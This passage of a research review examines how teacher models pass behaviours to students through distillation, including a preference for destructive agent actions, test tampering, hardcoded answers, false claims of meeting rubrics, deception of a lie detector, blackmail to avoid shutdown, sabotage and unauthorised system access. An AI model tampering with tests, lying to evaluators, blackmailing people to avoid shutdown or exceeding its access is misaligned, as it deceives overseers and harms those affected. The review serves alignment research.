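| Model | Destructive first, single plan | Destructive first, able to investigate | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

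When agents could investigate, both controls chose destructive actions first almost as rarely as the original model did. The deleting teacher's student still had a rate 20 points higher than the better-matched control, which is the best estimate of how much the teacher's preference contributed.

The size of the effect depended on how many harmless alternatives the agent had:

| Harmless alternatives | Original Llama | Student | Difference |
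|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 points |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 27.6 points |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 40.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 35.7 points |
| Full menu | 1.2% | 35.5% | 34.3 points |

With one alternative, the original model already chose destruction most of the time, so the student could not do much worse. More alternatives made both models safer, but the original improved much faster.

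It isn't clear what carried the preference. A second language model checked the filtered plans for destructive intent and found only one more to remove, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. The filtering itself may have conveyed the preference, because it removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', leaving plans for an unusual selection of tasks. But larger Qwen models showed the effect even though the filter kept most of their plans.

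Despite this preference, students almost always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction. When a teacher learned to delete only after a particular trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the rule. However, Dang and colleagues' teacher may have learned the rule too weakly for a fair test, and Amjith and colleagues cite other work in which such triggers did pass to students. Transfer from Llama to Qwen was also uncertain, since one of three students chose destructive actions less often than the original Qwen.

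### Ordinary distillation

All of these experiments gave the teacher its trait on purpose, and most made it very strong. Telling a model to think about owls all the time may affect every number it writes. A tendency that a model picked up by accident and shows only in certain situations might leave much less of a trace in unrelated data. The students also trained on very narrow data, whereas an ordinary student trains on a wide mixture that could reinforce the trait or erase it.

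The shared starting point also matters in practice. A company that trains a small model on answers from a different, larger one is in a setting where Tang and colleagues found weak transfer, at least if it trains on written answers alone. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model, has it write data, and then trains a fresh copy of the same original on that data. Self-distillation, described in the previous section as a way to protect a student's knowledge, also starts the teacher and student close together. Feng and colleagues note, however, that nobody knows whether the same patterns hold in its on-policy form.

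Ordinary distillation data also contain much more than numbers, so a teacher's habits can usually pass through the content itself. Subliminal learning is therefore a small part of what most students inherit, but reading and filtering the data are least likely to catch it. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. Dong and colleagues add that such tests need a matched control and the full amount of data the final student will use.

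## Cheating learned from a teacher model's solutions

Developers often have a teacher model attempt many problems, then train a student model on the attempts that pass an automatic test. If the teacher sometimes passes by tampering with the test, those attempts also end up in the student's training data.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a small number of such cheats. The researchers turned the number puzzle Countdown into a programming task with two files, one containing the puzzle and a blank for the solution, the other containing the test. The model could edit both files, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, weakening the test or making the puzzle easier. A second check, not used in training, compared each solution with the original puzzle. An attempt counted as a cheat if it passed the test but failed this check.

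When the teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, could not find a solution, it sometimes altered the test so that any answer would pass, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating.

The filter also removed the teacher's honest failures. If o4-mini got stuck and submitted a wrong answer, the attempt failed the test and never reached the student. Cheats were rare in the data, but they were the student's only examples of what to do when it couldn't find a solution.

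### How reward amplified a rare habit

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for passing the test and a small one for correct formatting. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

They then fine-tuned those six models on o4-mini's solutions before running the same reinforcement learning. All six cheated very little when reinforcement learning began. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, and Qwen3-8B also reached a high rate, though more slowly. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

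Khalifa and colleagues removed all of the cheating examples, about 190 out of 15,599, before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and changed nothing else. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and by the end the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is the best evidence that the examples caused the rise in cheating, and that, at least for this model, so few were enough to make it cheat nearly always instead of hardly ever.

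A few demonstrations may have made cheating frequent enough for reinforcement learning to build on, as extra cloning did for crafting in Minecraft. Each update used 256 attempts, eight at each of 32 puzzles. If a student cheats 1% of the time, an average update includes two or three cheats for the reward to reinforce. If it cheats once in a million attempts, it will produce one cheat in about 4,000 updates, and training lasted only a few hundred.

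Once a student has found the cheat, cheating passes every time, while an honest attempt passes only if it solves the puzzle. Cheating therefore has the largest reward advantage on the puzzles the student finds hardest. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheating also spread beyond these puzzles, and the share of puzzles the models solved honestly fell as it spread.

### Five, ten and twenty per cent

The smaller models may have cheated less because they had seen too few examples. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built data sets of 2,000 solutions each, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest solutions with cheats. They trained three models of about three billion parameters on each set, then applied the usual reinforcement learning.

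Versions with a larger share of cheats in their demonstrations generally began cheating earlier. With Llama 3.2-3B, all three versions ended up cheating about 80% of the time, and the share of cheats affected only how quickly they reached that rate. With Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the 5% versions levelled off at about 19% and 40%, while the others reached 45% to 52%.

The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but it reached 80% after training on only 100 cheats among 2,000. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have been worse at the puzzles, and cheating may have improved its results more.

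The Qwen2.5-3B result is also odd because the model cheated more when it learned from reward alone, about 60% of the time, than it did after training on any of the three contaminated data sets. It was one of two models that learned to cheat from reward alone. For a model that finds a cheat unaided, mostly honest demonstrations may reduce cheating even if they contain some cheats. The test had no version with 0% cheats, which would have helped to check this.

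### Did the demonstrations also set the form of cheating?

Khalifa and colleagues argue that demonstrations teach a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. They base this on two models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | o4-mini's solutions, then reward | Reward only |
| Puzzles on which it cheated | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Cheats that altered the test | 100% | 0% |
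| Cheats that altered the puzzle | 0% | 100% |

The 7B model did cheat the way o4-mini had. But the two models also differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller one but used LoRA for the larger. Either difference could affect which cheat a model finds first. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of training. They did this with Qwen2.5-3B, but their breakdown of cheats covers only its reward-only run.

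Altering the test also doesn't prove that a model had a bad teacher. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen3-4B model learned without demonstrations to earn reward by overwriting the function that evaluated its code. It learned this in every run, within about 100 steps.

Better evidence that a teacher can influence the form of cheating comes from outside programming. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained students to answer science questions, and a judge model graded the answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The teacher model saw the rubric when it wrote its example answers and was told to maximise the score. Students fine-tuned on these answers and then trained on the judge's scores increasingly *claimed* to have met the requirements. One such answer claimed to give a full derivation but contained none, and the judge gave it full marks.

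After 600 steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of these students' answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

In another run, Wang and colleagues did not tell the teacher model to maximise the score when it wrote its examples. The student then learned a different trick, writing outlines that earned credit without the content. This supports the idea that the teacher's examples influence which cheat emerges, although there was only one run of each kind.

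How the student learns from the teacher also matters. Wang and colleagues trained other students by on-policy distillation from a teacher that could see the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of the students' answers, and regrading barely changed their score. These students had trained on their own answers, never on complete answers by the teacher, so they may have had fewer chances to learn its claims of compliance.

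### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of their students ordinary programming problems, from the benchmarks HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The students could see up to three tests per problem, and others stayed hidden. A judge model looked for solutions that merely returned the answers to the visible tests. This is the share of such cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests:

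| Model | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was still at 3% on HumanEval after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, so nearly all of its rise came during reinforcement learning. The judge model agreed reasonably well with human annotators.

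In Countdown the students had learned to alter the test, but on the new tasks they wrote the expected answers into their solutions. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the students had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. This is slightly at odds with their claim that demonstrations teach a specific method, but both could be true if students use that method where it works and find others where it doesn't. The new tasks also used nearly the same prompt as Countdown, with two editable files and a statement that only passing the test would earn reward. Some of the transfer may depend on this familiar format.

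Models differ in how readily they use kinds of cheating they weren't fine-tuned on. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on examples of cheating and then tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for cheats, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases without being asked, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

### What filters miss

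Removing every cheat worked in Countdown because Khalifa and colleagues could check each solution exactly, and they only had to do this once, before training. Most tasks have no exact check, so some cheats will get through.

Removing only some of the cheating examples may achieve little. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 605 cheating examples and 605 harmless ones. It scored 63.5 out of 100 on a measure of cheating, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the cheats before training left the score unchanged. This isn't very surprising, since cheats still made up 43% of the data. Replacing the same 151 with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points. Unlike deletion, replacement shows the model what to do in situations where it might otherwise cheat.

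A model can get a correct final answer from a loophole without solving the problem. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), reinforcement learning produced a true accuracy of 48.4% on a set of mathematics problems when the prompts were clean and 5.7% when they contained a loophole. The paper's remedy keeps only correct answers, then filters out those that show signs of cheating in how training on them would change the model.

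If a filter used during reinforcement learning detects only some kinds of cheating, the model can still learn the others. In small experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), models trained with such filters still cheated, almost entirely in ways the filters could not detect.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that a model can learn to cheat from solutions even after a filter removes all the cheating ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. Passing every test required adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as cheating.

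The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this meant adding special cases. GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time.
2. Keep only honest solutions. The researchers drew ten attempts per problem, chose honest ones, filtered them again and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on what remained.

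After fine-tuning, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it trained on was honest. Cheating fell when the researchers trained on honest solutions and left the prompt in place.

The student probably learned to cheat from the reasoning that came before each solution. In half of the 146 examples, the teacher mentioned the tests. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered working around the wrong test before writing a correct solution.

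This resembles the imitation gap, with the system prompt as the privileged information. GPT-4o-mini reasoned at length about the tests because its prompt told it to pass them. The student's training data left out that prompt, so the student learned to reason this way without the instruction, which may make it cheat more often.

Training other models on the same 146 examples had mixed results. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both cheated a lot before this training. Presumably, the honest solutions reduce cheating while the reasoning increases it, so a model that already reasons a lot about passing tests is affected mainly by the solutions. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

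Subliminal learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini. It may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where teacher and student were the same model and the effect was strongest.

Readers of the work raised several objections, including one about the filter. It removes most solutions to problems that invite cheating, so the surviving examples could come mainly from problems where talk of passing tests does no harm. Drawing ten attempts per problem reduces this bias, because a problem stays in the data if even one attempt is honest, but the filter still removes any problem on which the model always cheats.

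The filter could also have missed some cheats, since the judge model missed two or three that ariana_azarbal found and removed by hand. A multiple-choice version, in which the model picked between an honest solution and a cheating one, needed no judge and showed the same effect.

A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning. If cheating didn't rise in that model, it would show that the reasoning was responsible. Training only on examples whose reasoning never mentions tests would also help. Until someone runs these experiments, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

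The researchers also found that training on the honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that were all cheats. This is less striking than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model could learn to cheat when told to, which need not carry over to other prompts. The researchers also doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

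### Reversing the prompts

Removing a good prompt from the training data might improve a model, just as removing a bad one can make it worse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests a version of this idea. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, such as "be honest". The training program then swaps in a prompt that permits or requests the misbehaviour, and trains the model on the answers as if it had written them under that prompt.

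Suppose the reward mistakenly favours some dishonest answers. Ordinary training would then teach the model to be dishonest under an ordinary prompt. With the swap, the model instead learns to be dishonest when the prompt allows it, which should carry over less to normal use. When the reward favours an honest answer, the swap teaches the model to be honest even when the prompt permits dishonesty.

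The prompts in these experiments differ as follows:

| Method | Prompt when the model writes | Prompt in training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages cheating | Neutral | Rises in some models |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Neutral or permissive | Falls compared with ordinary training |
| Inoculation prompting | Encourages cheating | The same | Almost none once the prompt is gone |

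Khalifa and colleagues tried a related method on their Countdown students (last row). The students cheated almost every time during training because the prompt told them about the loophole, but they hardly ever cheated when the prompt didn't mention it. Their honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly.

Recontextualization reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: chat answers written to satisfy a crude grading rule, code with special cases to pass incorrect tests, code that overwrote its evaluation function, and flattery. To test flattery, the researchers rewarded a Qwen3-8B model for the quality of its answers plus a quarter of their sycophancy score. Recontextualization produced less sycophantic answers than ordinary training, with about the same quality.

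In the chat task, swapping in a general instruction to overfit to the grading rule worked better than swapping in an instruction to use the exact cheat. This is useful because developers often don't know in advance what a model will learn to exploit.

A separate experiment used a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. An honest answer scored 1, a lie that got past the detector 2 and a detected lie −1. A lie picked at random would score 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, less than an honest answer. But a model can learn which lies the detector misses, and those score twice as much as honest answers. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences based on these scores and then trained Llama 3.1-8B against it. Recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training and to a higher reward when lies scored 0. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the deception also limited how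 much the model improved.

Recontextualization is not always worth using. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception slightly more than recontextualization did. Recontextualization also trains the model on answers that don't match their prompts, which may teach it to ignore instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, only about a quarter of the model's answers were deceptive at the start, but after swapping the prompts, every training prompt could tell it to lie. After the flattery training, recontextualized models scored about 2% lower on a test of following precise instructions. It can also be harder to get these models to misbehave on request, which a developer may need when debugging a test environment.

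It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the prompts' wording. Generating answers under one prompt and training on them under another makes the reinforcement learning updates more conservative, and in the lie-detector experiment even random instructions could help. The wording still made a difference, but part of the benefit seems to come from the model changing less. The experiments were fairly short, and the researchers suspect the method could weaken over longer training if the model comes to behave the same way under both prompts.

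## Demonstrations written to teach good conduct

In the perfect-labels experiment, some models cheated more after training on honest answers that a model had written under a prompt encouraging it to cheat. Developers can use the same method to teach good conduct. They show a model written principles while it writes responses, discard the poor responses, and train a student on the rest with the principles removed. The student should then follow the principles without being shown them.

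### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with its o-series reasoning models. It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and then:

1. OpenAI puts the safety rules relevant to a request into the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A grader model that can see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
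3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains.
4. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, with the same grader supplying rewards.

The rules are privileged information, but they cause less trouble than the planner's map did in house-searching, because they stay the same across examples while the map changes with each house. The written reasoning also refers to the relevant rules, so the student can learn them. Older methods used such rules only to choose or grade answers, so the student had to infer them from the results.

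On OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the safety data.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the method on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike OpenAI, they used separate, mostly larger reasoning models as teachers. The larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half of its general ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

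The students learned to reason about safety but sometimes still gave a harmful final answer. In many of these cases, when the student tried the same request eight more times, it answered safely more than half the time. The harmful answers also looked more like those of the student's original model, judging by how similar the student's internal representations were to that model's.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the least similar of eight answers, which cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They describe the loss of performance as minimal, but scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning mostly taught the model to refuse, so any answer that doesn't refuse might look more like the original model's, whatever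 caused it.

### Direct examples and advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data tested at Anthropic to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes did seriously harmful things when they acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Another scenario tempts it to sabotage research, and a third tempts it to frame someone for a crime.

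Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so it covered situations like these poorly. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction. In a version of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the story gave it a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on direct examples. Claude generated scenarios similar to the test, and a judge model kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Although these examples closely resembled the test, training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

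Next, they added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training. The best instructions were to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The responses now discussed *why* the model should not do the harmful thing, and training on them worked far better.

The last kind of data in this comparison was advice, where the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and instead suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

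These are the average rates of misbehaviour across the three scenarios:

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Direct examples | 30 million | 15% |
| Direct examples with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| Direct examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data did as well as 28 times as much direct data. (Kutasov and colleagues also describe the advice result as zero, but their other figures imply about 1%.)

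A separate automated audit covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on direct examples improved the targeted score but did not reduce misalignment in this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result of the models compared, which included one trained on the 85-million-token set.

Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on direct examples and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. It does show that training on scenarios like the test can improve the score while leaving most of the problem in place.

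### Reasons, variety and distance

The advice data might have transferred better because they gave reasons, covered more varied situations, or were so unlike the test that the model had to learn something general. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

The evidence is strongest for including reasons in the responses. The direct examples with and without reasons used the same type of scenario, and the model behaved well in both sets. The student never saw the extra instructions, so the improvement must have come from the text of the responses. Results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts. But the instructions may also have changed the responses in other ways, and this comparison used the targeted test rather than the audit, so it doesn't show that reasons alone improve audit results.

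Kutasov and colleagues tested variety separately, using reinforcement learning. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but kept the users' requests fixed, so the setting of each request changed while the moral problem in it stayed the same. Scores on the targeted scenarios improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

The comparison did not isolate the effect of distance from the test. The advice data differed from the direct examples in subject, but Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to match the relevant part of Anthropic's principles. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data, so advice alone is not enough. A fair test of distance would require rewriting the direct examples in the same way before comparing the two datasets on the audit.

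### Describing good conduct

All of these data are demonstrations, since the student learns to produce the response it should give. Developers can also train a model on documents that describe good conduct. If an article states that Claude doesn't deceive people, training on it makes the model more likely to write that sentence. Whether the model also becomes more honest depends on how it generalises. Stories fall between demonstrations and descriptions, because an AI character acts and the narrator can explain its reasons, but the model is not answering a user.

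Training a model on descriptions of behaviour can change how it behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents with no examples of cheating (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, and documents that described it as never doing this lowered the rate to 2.9%. Realistic further training made these effects much weaker.

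Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about *Claude's Constitution*, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. The constitution sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a base model on these documents, then on ordinary chats. A set of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a set with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they can't be compared directly with the advice result.

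Stories alone also helped, with just 14 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about AIs staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues chose the stories to show good mental health, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Models trained on both the documents and good chat examples improved on every measure in a lighter version of the audit.

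Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the model answers. The documents taught the facts better, but the two differed less on open-ended questions. Both versions *describe* Claude, so we can't tell from this comparison whether documents work better than demonstrations of good conduct.

### Weaker results at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less benefit. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs make good choices, a second on documents in which AIs make bad choices, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which argues that habits learned in pretraining can be hard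 to overwrite.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour may help just by making the subject more prominent, whichever choice the AI in the document makes.

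Blackmail was one of the few exceptions. The model trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour, which agrees with Anthropic's result. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about Claude by name and followed the documents with some safety training. Either difference could explain why the benefits they found spread further.

### Beliefs that did not survive a bad reward

When a model learns to cheat on programming tasks because of a flawed reward, it sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting can prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether teaching a Llama model the same thing beforehand, with about 56,000 documents, would also protect it. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for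 developers to find flaws.

The documents seemed to work, since the model praised reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, where cheating earned reward.

After learning to cheat, the model given the documents was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat. The documents had made the model more willing to use blackmail against a monitoring system even before it learned to cheat, but it still scored worse when the researchers left out the blackmail test.

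A control experiment showed that documents can influence what a model learns later. The model first trained on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. After it learned to cheat, it gave moral reasons based on consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of documents differ in other ways, and the study used one model and one set of tasks.

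The study doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*. Its documents said that cheating was fine, whereas Anthropic's described an AI that behaves well, and the study's reinforcement learning rewarded cheating instead of harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if training encouraged it. But Jose and Stastny show that asking a model about its values can be a poor test of whether training has changed them deeply.

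They also cite a study by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger that is more directly relevant to the choice between documents and demonstrations. In that study, adding documents to chat examples based on a constitution did not improve alignment, and the resulting models were misaligned in more of the special conditions tested.

### Caution outside the tests

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which comes from the same company. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same problem there with direct examples, and their better results came from particular kinds of data and a limited set of tests.

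Training can generalise more widely in some cases. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for good behaviour in realistic scenarios instead of having it copy examples. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data.

Real incidents are a harder test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames the incidents partly on poor operational security, and partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Kutasov and colleagues had built their direct examples around almost the same temptation, a strong goal and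 an unethical way to reach it.
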